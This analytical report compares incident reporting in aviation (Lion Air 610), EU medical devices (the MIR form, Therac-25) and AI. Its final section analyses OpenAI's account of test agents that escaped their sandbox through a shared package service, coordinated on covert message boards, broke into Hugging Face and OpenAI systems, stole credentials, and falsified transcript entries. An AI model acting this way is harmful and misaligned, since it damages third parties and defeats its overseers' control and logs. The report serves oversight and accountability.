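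Some of the best evidence is recorded before anyone knows an investigation will need it, because flight recorders run on every flight of the aircraft that carry them. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control movements, and the cockpit voice recorder captures conversations and alarms. The lead investigator takes control of the recorders immediately, and everyone involved must preserve relevant documents and recordings. Under Article 13 of the accident regulation, this specifically includes preventing the erasure of cockpit sounds after a flight.

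Flight recorders are much better at capturing what a crew did than why they did it. In the Lion Air case described below, the recordings showed that the captain kept correcting the aircraft's nose-down movements but did not tell the first officer about the problem when handing over control. The investigators could not determine whether the captain was too busy, was unaware how much correction was needed, or assumed that the first officer would notice.

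### How an accident report is organised

An accident report under Annex 13 has four main parts. "Factual information" covers the flight, the aircraft, the crew, the weather, the recorders, the wreckage and any tests. "Analysis" interprets those facts. "Conclusions" lists the findings and the causes or contributing factors, and "Safety recommendations" proposes changes. According to the aviation safety guide *Investigation*, the analysis should use only information documented in the factual part.

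This separation lets readers challenge the explanation without disputing the evidence. If a manufacturer thinks that investigators misjudged a pilot's reaction, it can offer another interpretation of the same recorder data. The separation also makes it harder for investigators to introduce a convenient fact halfway through an argument. However, it makes reports longer and more repetitive, since a single event may appear in the factual part, the analysis and the findings.

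The conclusions may list "causes and/or contributing factors" because states could not all be expected to use the same term. ICAO's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), a paper for an international meeting of investigators, reviewed the use of "cause" instead of "contributing factors". In a text from the same meeting, ICAO (2008) let states use either term or both and asked for a definition of "contributing factors". ICAO revised the report format in 2010 and added the definition in 2013.

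Annex 13 defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to" the accident or incident. A contributing factor is something whose absence would have made the accident or incident less likely or its consequences less severe. A blocked emergency exit could therefore be a contributing factor even if it had no part in causing the crash. Neither term implies fault or legal liability.

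*Removal of Causes in Final Reports* (2023), by the pilots' federation IFALPA, argues that final accident reports should not use the word "cause", because accidents result from many connected circumstances that a few lines cannot summarise. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators have never used the word or have stopped using it. Pilots have an interest in this change because "pilot error" is a common short explanation for a crash, but the argument is still a good one. Like the similar criticism of the single root cause in other fields, it has the drawback that a long list of factors can hide the important ones.

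States send accident data to ICAO through ADREP. EU member states also add completed investigation reports to the European Central Repository, which holds occurrence reports too, so an analyst can check whether a factor in a crash had already appeared in minor events.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the crash and followed Annex 13. The EU regulations did not govern its work.

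The 737 MAX had a new automatic function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On this aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew could no longer control the aircraft.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) lists 89 findings and nine contributing factors but has no separate list of causes. The findings include every significant event or condition in the accident sequence, whether or not it was causal. The contributing factors include the design of MCAS, a faulty sensor repair, missing entries in the maintenance log and poor coordination between the pilots.

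The first factor concerns assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. The table shows the steps from the evidence for this factor to a recommendation. In the table, "trim" means adjusting the stabiliser so that a pilot no longer has to pull hard on the control column.

| Stage | What KNKT recorded or concluded |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The captain pulled back on the column within 2 seconds of the first MCAS activation, but applied electric trim only after MCAS had moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds. At the second activation, the captain used trim after 8 seconds |
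| Analysis | Boeing had followed guidance that assumed a response within 3 seconds, and expected pilots to trim away the remaining force |
| Findings | The pilots reacted to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS itself, and did not consistently trim as Boeing had assumed |
| Contributing factor | The assumptions about pilots' responses were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect |
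| Recommendation | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should work with other regulators to review such assumptions and change certification so that they are validated |

KNKT asked why Boeing had expected a faster response, and found the captain's delay in trimming understandable because he had first used the column. Its recommendation therefore concerns the assumptions behind aircraft design, which could also be wrong for other aircraft. An investigation that stopped at the recorder data might instead have concluded that the captain trimmed too late. The case also shows that following the accepted guidelines can still contribute to an accident.

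Other parts of the analysis explain why Boeing did not discover the problem earlier. The original design allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It tested unintended activation in the simulator only up to 0.6 degrees. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations at the new limit were enough to reach the maximum.

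Boeing had also classified the hazard as "major", a category that did not require a fault tree. KNKT argues that more rigorous analysis could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. The mistaken assumption about pilots thus affected the expected reaction time and also determined how thoroughly Boeing examined the design.

One of KNKT's supporting calculations is weaker because it rests on a single failure. It estimates that about 250 aircraft had flown 2,000 hours each, or 500,000 hours. With two sensors per aircraft, one failure is a rate of one in a million sensor hours, ten times the limit of one in 10 million that KNKT gives for a hazardous failure. If the true rate had been exactly at the limit, the expected number of failures in a million sensor hours would have been 0.1, and the probability of at least one would have been 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. The calculation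 alone does not establish that the sensors failed too often. The case against relying on one sensor remains strong, because MCAS had no second reading it could use to detect an error.

KNKT is more cautious about the sensor's installation. An engineer supplied photographs as evidence of a satisfactory test, but investigators established that the photographs did not show the accident aircraft. The engineer also had not recorded the test values. In its seventh contributing factor, KNKT therefore states only that it could not determine whether the test had been done properly. This is a useful way to report an incomplete causal finding, since KNKT identifies a weakness without claiming to know exactly what happened.

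KNKT lists the nine factors in chronological order and says that the order does not indicate how much each contributed. Design decisions come first because they happened first. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, nevertheless writes that the report concluded Boeing was the "catalyst" for the disaster. Readers often look for a main culprit even when investigators have deliberately avoided naming one.

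### From recommendations to action

Article 18 of the EU accident regulation gives the recipient of a safety recommendation 90 days to report what action it has taken or is considering and, where appropriate, how long that action will take. If the recipient decides not to act, it must explain why. Investigators have 60 days to assess the reply, and must give reasons if they disagree with a decision not to act. They record the recommendation and the response in a central database.

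Recipients do not have to accept a recommendation. Regulators keep the power to compel changes, because investigators would find it harder to remain independent if they enforced their own proposals. But the regulation requires recipients to reply in writing, which makes inaction visible.

Investigators can issue recommendations at any stage, so urgent changes do not have to wait for the final report. KNKT made two recommendations in its preliminary report on the Lion Air accident. One asked the airline to help pilots decide properly whether to continue a flight in an unairworthy aircraft, and Lion Air responded in February 2019 by giving this more emphasis in its training.

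The final report also lists measures that companies had already taken to address specific weaknesses. Boeing was changing MCAS to compare both sensors, to stay inactive if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and to act only once for each high-angle event. Collins Aerospace added tests to its sensor maintenance manual in August 2019.

### Missing reports, late reports and rival explanations

An occurrence report can reach the right organisation and still omit important information. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS activated 12 times before the crew regained control by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. A stall warning stayed on throughout the flight.

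The captain reported the disagreement between the airspeed and altitude readings but did not mention the stall warning, the difficulty of controlling the aircraft or the switches that had solved the problem. The manager on duty thought it was a routine fault. The airline's safety department did not process the report until office hours the next day, after Flight 610 had taken off at about 6:20 a.m.

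KNKT later concluded that the earlier flight had been a serious incident, which it should have investigated. The next crew needed the information within hours, so a 72-hour deadline like the EU's would not have helped. A complete entry in the maintenance log might have helped, but the earlier crew could not have reported everything, because the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not working on that aircraft.

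KNKT also found signs of a wider reporting problem at Lion Air. Only about 5 percent of the reports in the airline's December 2018 safety summary concerned hazards, while most described events that had already happened. KNKT considered the training on identifying hazards too short. Legal protection encourages people to report, but they also need to recognise hazards and know which details to include.

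Accident reports, by contrast, are thorough but can arrive late. EU investigators must publish within 12 months "if possible", and otherwise release an interim statement on each anniversary of the event. KNKT published its Lion Air report on 25 October 2019, four days before the first anniversary. The global record is less encouraging. IFALPA warned in April 2026 that delayed, incomplete or unpublished reports deprive the industry of critical safety lessons.

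A similar accident can happen before investigators publish their final report. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin reminding pilots of the existing procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. This was a reasonable first measure, but it still relied on the assumptions that pilots would recognise the failure and respond correctly. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed after another sensor failure on 10 March 2019, more than seven months before KNKT published its conclusion about those assumptions.

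The Ethiopian investigation also shows how states can disagree about causes. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part. The US investigation authority, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes its support for both investigations under Annex 13 in *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash, and the NTSB publicly objected to parts of it.

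Ethiopia and the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The NTSB argued that Ethiopia had given too little attention to the crew's performance, and that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures available at the time. It also believed that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, whereas Ethiopia attributed the failure to an electrical fault linked to production quality. The cause affects the remedy, because better manufacturing would do little to prevent bird strikes.

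National interests may influence such disputes. Ethiopia investigated a crash involving its own national airline, and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing designed and built the aircraft. These interests don't show that either side was wrong, but they are reasons to examine the evidence rather than rely on an authority's reputation.

Annex 13 partly addresses disagreements over a report. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the investigating state should append any comments it does not accept from participating states. KNKT's report includes Lion Air's comments in an appendix. In the Ethiopian case, the NTSB complained that the final report only linked to an outdated version of its comments, so readers of the report alone would not have seen the NTSB's full objections.

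## The European incident report for medical devices

When a medical device harms someone in the EU, the manufacturer itself investigates and reports the cause to the authorities. This makes device reporting a closer match for the Code of Practice than aviation accident investigation, in which an independent authority looks for the causes. But the manufacturer has to fill in a detailed form, the Manufacturer Incident Report (MIR), using separate codes for the problem, the findings and the conclusion.

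### Who reports, and when

Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* requires manufacturers to report serious incidents involving medical devices on the EU market. A serious incident is one that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. A pump that delivers the wrong dose can therefore be reportable even if a nurse notices in time to prevent harm. Manufacturers must also report "field safety corrective actions", such as recalls. They do not have to report expected side effects individually if they have already documented and quantified them.

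The maximum time for a report depends on the harm.

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days after the manufacturer learns of the threat |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days after it learns of the incident |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after it learns of the incident |

Within these limits, the manufacturer must report as soon as it establishes that its device caused the incident, or that this is reasonably possible. For a death, suspicion is enough. The time limit runs from when the manufacturer learns of the incident, so taking longer to assess causation does not extend it. If a hospital tells a manufacturer about a death on 1 March, the report is due by 11 March, even if the device has not yet arrived for examination. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

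*Medical Devices*, guidance from the Croatian regulator HALMED, lists factors a manufacturer should consider when judging a possible link between a device and an incident. They include medical plausibility, healthcare professionals' opinions, the manufacturer's own preliminary assessment and evidence of similar incidents.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes a proposal to extend the 15-day limit to 30 days for incidents that do not involve a death, a serious deterioration in health or a public health threat. The European Parliament's health committee published its draft report on the wider revision on 1 July 2026, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly July 2026* (2026).

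A manufacturer can submit an incomplete initial report and correct or add to it in follow-up reports. The final report gives the findings, the conclusions and any corrective action. Articles 87 to 89 set no deadline for the final report, but each initial or follow-up report must state when the next one is expected, which at least gives the authority a date to enforce.

The authority monitors the manufacturer's investigation, evaluates whether the corrective action is adequate, and can intervene or start an independent investigation. If a patient or hospital reports an incident directly to the authority, the manufacturer must either file its own report or explain why the incident is not serious. The authority can reject that explanation and require a report.

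### The form's questions about causes

Manufacturers must now use version 7.3.1 of the Manufacturer Incident Report (MIR). The Commission had planned to require it from November 2025, but the form contained too many errors. *Updated European Manufacturer Incident Report Version 7.3.1*, by the consultants Boldrick and Pugh (2025), gives 1 May 2026 as the date the December 2025 edition became mandatory. Their *European Commission Publishes Third Update of 2026 to MIR version 7.3.1* (2026) reports another correction on 7 May 2026. Until further notice, the Commission accepts every edition of version 7.3.1 from December 2025 onwards.

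Veeva, whose software fills in the form automatically, lists all the form's fields. The table shows the main ones that concern causes, in their original order.

| Field | What the manufacturer enters |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | A comprehensive description of the incident |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | Codes for the device problem and the effects on the patient |
| 4.1 | Preliminary results, first corrective actions and further investigations planned |
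| 4.2a | Its evaluation of possible root causes and causative factors, and its conclusion |
| 4.2c | Whether it has confirmed the root cause |
| 4.2d | Whether it has reviewed the risk assessment, and whether the assessment is still adequate |
| 4.2e and 4.2f | Codes for the investigation, its findings, its conclusion and the component involved |
| 4.2g and 4.2h | Corrective and preventive action, with a schedule |
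| 4.3 | Numbers of similar serious incidents and of devices on the market |

Section 3 contains what the manufacturer learned from the person who first reported the incident, such as a nurse or patient. Section 4 contains the manufacturer's own analysis. If a nurse reports that a pump stopped without an alarm and the manufacturer concludes that the nurse ignored the alarm, a regulator can see the disagreement by comparing the two sections.

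In causal reports, a plausible explanation often gradually comes to be treated as an established one. Field 4.2c addresses this by requiring manufacturers to state whether they have confirmed the cause. A manufacturer that considers a loose connector the likely cause must therefore say so if it has not confirmed this. However, manufacturers do not have to state how they confirmed a cause or how confident they are, so one that reproduced the failure 50 times and one that found a scratch on a returned part could both report a confirmed cause.

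As under the Code, an incident can show that earlier risk estimates were wrong. A device manufacturer that decides not to review its risk assessment must give a reason on the form.

On the form, the manufacturer also gives a schedule for the corrective actions. There is no field for test results showing that the actions work, but the manufacturer can include these results in its description or final comments.

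### What each code describes

The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from several countries agree on common rules. Its guide to choosing codes (IMDRF, 2026) includes a question for most of the annexes. The questions below are shortened.

| Annex | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | What problem did someone observe with the device? | A070504, premature discharge of battery |
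| B | How did the manufacturer investigate? | B01, testing of the actual or suspected device |
| C | What did the investigation find? | C0201, electrical or electronic component problem |
| D | What was the root cause? | D02, cause traced to component failure |
| E | What signs or symptoms did the person have? | E0108, concussion |
| F | What were the consequences for the person? | F1905, device revision or replacement |
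| G | Which component was involved? | G0201201, capacitor |

Longer codes are generally more specific. A0401 means that something broke, and A040103 means that it broke into small pieces. The person choosing a code should use the most specific one that fits. An analyst can still count all the breakages together because the longer code begins with the shorter one.

One of the guide's examples shows why the problem, the finding and the conclusion need separate codes. Surgeons removed an implant because its battery had run down too early. The manufacturer found that a faulty capacitor, a small part that stores electrical charge, was drawing too much current. On a form with a single box for the cause, someone could easily have entered "battery failure" on the first day and never updated it.

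With separate codes, the early discharge remains the A code when investigators add an electrical component problem as the finding and component failure as the conclusion. They also change the component code from "battery" to "capacitor". A better battery might have lasted longer but would not have repaired the capacitor.

IMDRF applies similar reasoning to alarms. If a device warns of a low battery and shuts down soon after a full charge, the manufacturer should code the early discharge and the shutdown. The alarm worked as intended, so it is not a problem with the device.

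The separation does not guarantee a good explanation. In another example, a hip implant broke when the patient fell while playing a sport. The manufacturer confirmed the break and found no production fault. It coded the finding as "separation problem", which adds almost nothing to the original code for a break, and the conclusion as "failure to follow instructions", because the instructions advised against sport. The codes do not show whether the implant should have survived such a fall, or whether the patient received the instructions.

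Another example in the guide is an AI system for chest X-rays that failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with an existing lung disease. The observed problem is a false negative result. Investigators found that the training data included too few elderly patients with several illnesses. The finding is therefore a problem with the AI's training or validation, and the conclusion is that this process caused the failure.

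They had also seen the problem only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The codes do not include this, so a regulator would need the written description to ask why testing before the update had not revealed the error.

### Comparing incidents with devices on the market

The final report must include the number of similar serious incidents and the number of devices on the market, both for stated periods and regions. Item 9 of the Code covers patterns but does not require a denominator.

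Suppose 40,000 pumps of one type were in use last year and 8 stopped without warning. This year, 16 have stopped. If the number of pumps is unchanged and the true rate is still 8 a year, the probability of at least 16 failures is about 0.8 percent, assuming failures are independent. That would justify looking for a new cause. If the number of pumps has doubled to 80,000, 16 failures is the number expected at the old rate.

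The rate depends on what the manufacturer counts. A pump in a cupboard cannot fail during treatment, so counting every pump sold makes the rate look lower than counting only those in use. The form therefore has a field for what the denominator counts.

The manufacturer also states in the report how it identified similar incidents. Counting by the observed problem would combine all pumps that stopped, even if some had a bad battery and others a software fault. Counting by the investigation's finding would separate these causes but omit incidents that nobody had finished investigating. A manufacturer can also use its own codes, which may be more precise but are harder for a regulator to compare with another company's.

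Article 88 separately requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks and may create unacceptable risks. The manufacturer specifies the statistical method and observation period in its monitoring plan, which makes it harder to choose a convenient period after seeing the figures.

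### Coding a Therac-25 overdose

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only 11 of the machines were in use. The case long predates the MIR, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes it in enough detail to test the form's codes on a difficult investigation.

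The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable placed the right equipment in the beam's path for each treatment. If the machine used the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiotherapy machine at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software could miss a correction made during that time. The software left the beam at X-ray strength but moved the turntable to the electron position.

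The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose that was too low. The operator resumed the treatment, and the machine fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the intended dose.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the company maintained that the machine could not have given an overdose. AECL suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found no evidence that the machine could cause one. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April.

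Four days later, the same operator made a similar correction, and another patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which occurred only when the operator typed quickly.

The table shows how the March accident is coded at three points in time. Some entries are written in words and the others as codes from IMDRF's guide.

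| Annex | First report, March 1986 | If AECL had closed the case on 7 April | Updated report, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: problem | Treatment stopped with an underdose message; possible wrong dose | The same | Radiation overdose |
| B: investigation | B21, not yet determined | B01, testing of the device | B01, and B15, analysis of information from the user |
| C: finding | C21, results pending | C19, no device problem found | Software timing problem |
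| D: conclusion | D16, not yet available | D15, cause not established | D01, cause traced to device design |
| E: symptoms | E2330, pain | E2330 | Severe radiation injury |
| F: consequences | F12, serious injury | F12 | F02, death |
| G: component | G07003, insufficient information | G07001, no applicable component | G02008, computer software |

The September column separates the problem, an overdose, from its cause, the software's failure to process a quick correction. An analyst searching for other timing faults could therefore find the case even if those faults had caused different symptoms. The international disease classification has a similar category, which Find-A-Code's *XE3RD Software timing problem in device identified* defines as a problem caused by software modules running in the wrong order or at the wrong time.

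The first row shows a weakness in the idea of an "observed problem". The operator saw an underdose message because the machine had measured the dose incorrectly. The patient's injuries were better evidence, but AECL did not accept that an overdose had caused them. The same difficulty could arise with an AI agent that incorrectly reports that it completed its task safely.

The 7 April column would also pass as a complete final report, because it has a code for every annex and "cause not established" accurately describes what AECL knew. But a reader could not have told from those codes that the machine was about to injure another patient.

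### The missing hardware and the early complaints

AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. AECL left much of this protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. According to Leveson and Turner, users of a Therac-20 in Chicago later discovered that its software contained the same error, which blew fuses on that machine but did not cause an overdose.

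The comparison suggests that the missing hardware was at least as important as the programming error, but the IMDRF codes do not show this. "Cause traced to device design" fits both the error and the decision to remove the interlocks. The component code identifies only the software, since a missing interlock is hard to record as the component involved.

The omission affects the remedy. On 17 January 1987, a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient because of a different programming error. A counter returned to zero after 255, and the software skipped a check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. Correcting the error that caused the Tyler accidents would not have prevented this one. A hardware interlock could have prevented the accidents at both sites, and AECL's final correction plan included an independent hardware shutdown.

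The codes also leave out how AECL handled the earlier complaints. After the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL replied that it could not. After the third, at Yakima in December 1985, AECL told the hospital that its machine could not have caused the injury. In March 1986, when the Tyler hospital asked about other accidents, AECL said it knew of no overdoses.

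Field 4.3 of the modern form would have made that answer harder to defend because, counting the March accident, four patients had received overdoses on a type of machine with only 11 units in use. The rate would still have depended on the denominator. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients. If all 11 had treated 500 each, the rate per patient would have been 4 in 5,500, or about 0.07 percent, and a reader who saw only that figure might have thought the problem was rare. The numerator could also have been close to zero if AECL had counted only accidents in which it had confirmed an overdose.

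AECL made a different mistake after the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The company could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that detected the turntable's position. It changed the switch system and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, although it admitted that it could not be certain of the cause.

A manufacturer in AECL's position might choose "cause traced to component failure" as its conclusion. Separate codes would keep it from entering the overdose as the cause, but not from entering a guess. Field 4.2c is more useful, because AECL would have had to state that it had not confirmed the root cause.

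The question about the risk assessment would also have been useful. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, even though software controlled the beam and the turntable. An honest review after the first overdose should have identified that gap. But a manufacturer convinced that an overdose was impossible might still have declared the assessment adequate.

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information exists about AECL's software development and management. An independent investigation under today's Article 89 could cover both, but the MIR has no specific field for them.

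### Keeping the device as it was

The physicist at Tyler could reproduce the fault because the machine still ran the software that had caused the accident. If AECL had installed a new version before then, the hospital might never have learned why typing speed mattered.

Under Article 89(1) of the device regulation, a manufacturer must tell the authorities before any investigation that would alter the device, or a sample of its batch, in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. For example, cutting open a sealed pump may reveal a broken wire but make it impossible to test whether water could have entered.

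The rule requires manufacturers to notify the authority but not to get its permission. It applies to investigations, and it is less clear whether it also covers repairs. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to report a field safety corrective action before they take it, unless the matter is urgent. The authority would therefore normally learn about a planned software replacement in advance and could ask the manufacturer to keep an unchanged device.

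Article 73(6) of the AI Act repeats the rule almost word for word for high-risk AI systems. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Neither Article 55 nor Measures 9.1 to 9.4 of the Code contains an equivalent rule for general-purpose models.

Measure 9.4 requires providers to keep documentation, but not the system itself. A provider could keep a complete log of an incident but replace the model version, the safety filter and the agent's test environment, leaving no reliable way to replay the incident.

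Software is easier to preserve than a physical device such as a pump, because engineers can copy it and experiment on the copy. A Signatory could save the model's weights, its settings and the surrounding software before making changes, without necessarily delaying an urgent fix. It should also record, as early as possible, the state of any outside website or server involved in the incident.

### Missing reports and undetermined causes

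Even a well-designed form covers only the incidents that someone reports. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. It found that the Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. At the time, US rules required manufacturers and importers to report, but not hospitals. Congress extended the duty to health-care facilities in 1990.

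That figure comes from the 1980s and cannot be used to estimate under-reporting in Europe today, but the EU regulation has a similar weak point. Manufacturers must report, while member states need only "encourage and enable" healthcare professionals, users and patients to do so, although national law may go further.

Under-reporting also distorts trends. As in aviation, reports may rise only because people are reporting a larger share of the problems, for instance after publicity about a fault. The MIR requires the number of devices on the market, but that figure does not correct for this.

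Submitted reports may contain little about the cause. IMDRF provides codes for missing information so that a manufacturer can submit a fully coded first report even if it knows only the device's name. A final report cannot include the codes for an undetermined investigation method, pending results or an unavailable conclusion.

A final report can still conclude "cause not established". At least 7 of the guide's 20 worked examples end with that code or with a more specific one for causes that were linked to the device but not identified further. The examples are meant to teach coding, so they don't indicate how often real investigations fail to find a cause, but they do show that regulators accept an undetermined cause as a result.

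The code for "cause not established" also covers quite different situations. In one example, a patient died after a defibrillator correctly withheld a shock, and the manufacturer ruled out a device problem. In another, a dialysis machine failed to warn of air in a tube, but the manufacturer received neither the machine nor its logs and could not read the serial number. Only the first case gives any reassurance about the device.

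The findings codes help separate the two. The defibrillator case has C1902, "device problem excluded", and the dialysis case has C20, "no findings available". An analyst who counts only the conclusions would miss this difference. The release notes from IMDRF (2026) list C1902 among that year's additions.

*Global Medical Device Adverse Event Coding* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2024) warns that frequent use of catch-all codes defeats the purpose of analysing trends. If 100 reports are coded only as "insufficient information", a regulator cannot tell from the codes whether they describe one recurring fault or 100 unrelated ones. The written descriptions may contain the answer, but someone would have to read all of them.

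## OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion on 26 August. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office, but whatever it filed is not public. The technical report is an imperfect substitute for that filing because OpenAI did not write it to satisfy Measure 9.2.

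The technical report is still a useful test of the nine items because it is a Signatory's attempt to explain a real incident in detail. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so the initial report was due by 25 July if the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach applied. The technical report appeared on 26 August, when OpenAI was still building several remedies. Even if the incident had counted as resolved that day, the final report would not have been due until 25 October. The technical report is therefore most fairly compared with a late intermediate report, which may leave some causes open.

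### From the first signs to public disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with cyberattacks. The agents worked in isolated sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. The agents used that service as an improvised message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

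| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known message asking other agents for a missing file |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices this and the message board |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
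| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity makes the service crash. Security staff discover the compromise and rebuild the service, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 and 20 July | A second security alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack |
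| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of linked servers in less than 13 hours.

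Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the break-in did not affect customer data or products and did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. The break-in did set off the alert on 19 July.

OpenAI's account goes back to May rather than starting on 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, so it includes three occasions on which its staff might have intervened. It also discloses that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but the activity does show that agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts six weeks earlier.

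It is less clear why the attack ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack had already slowed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that many agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped by early on 12 July, most of them at the same moment. METR, which evaluates AI models, does not know why they stopped, and OpenAI does not explain it in the technical report. If chance limited the damage, the intrusion is weaker evidence that existing defences can contain such an attack.

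### The nine items

The table sets OpenAI's published account beside Measure 9.2.

| Item | Result | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | Answered | Dates for the intrusion, the break-in at OpenAI and the earlier events |
| 2. Harm and victims | Partly answered | The systems and repositories affected, but not how many people's data the agents reached |
| 3. Chain of events | Answered | A timeline to the minute, starting on 20 April |
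| 4. Model involved | Partly answered | One commercial model by name, and the main model only by description |
| 5. Available material | Partly answered | A general description of the records OpenAI reviewed, with no inventory or list of gaps |
| 6. Response | Answered | Containment steps and a long plan of further measures |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Absent | Advice to other companies only |
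| 8. Root cause analysis | Partly answered | Much on training and security, little on decisions by staff |
| 9. Patterns from market monitoring | Absent | Patterns from training and testing only |

The gap under item 7 would be acceptable in a real filing, since recommendations are optional. Item 5 is weaker than it looks. OpenAI says that it studied millions of records of model activity, but METR found that most of the transcripts it received were missing some activity, and that at least 96 of about 1,300 contained false entries that agents had created deliberately. OpenAI states that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This conflicts with METR's finding unless OpenAI means only that agents did not alter the logs afterwards.

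The events of May and June came from training and testing, so they belong under item 8 instead of item 9. But the technical report does not mention the agents' takeover of the German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials probably knew of the takeover by 26 August, and including it would have helped readers judge how common the behaviour was.

### A prototype outside the rules?

For item 4, OpenAI names GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, but identifies the main model only as an "internal-only research model". METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

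OpenAI supplies much of what a regulator would want to know about the prototype. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and it ran with reduced safeguards. But OpenAI does not give its name or version, so outsiders cannot check whether a later incident involves the same model or one derived from it. A third model, from the same family as OpenAI's next commercial model, Astra, took part in the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July.

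OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so it might fall outside the Act's rules. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, bases this argument on three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, points to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before market placement. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* likewise concludes that the duty to report may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

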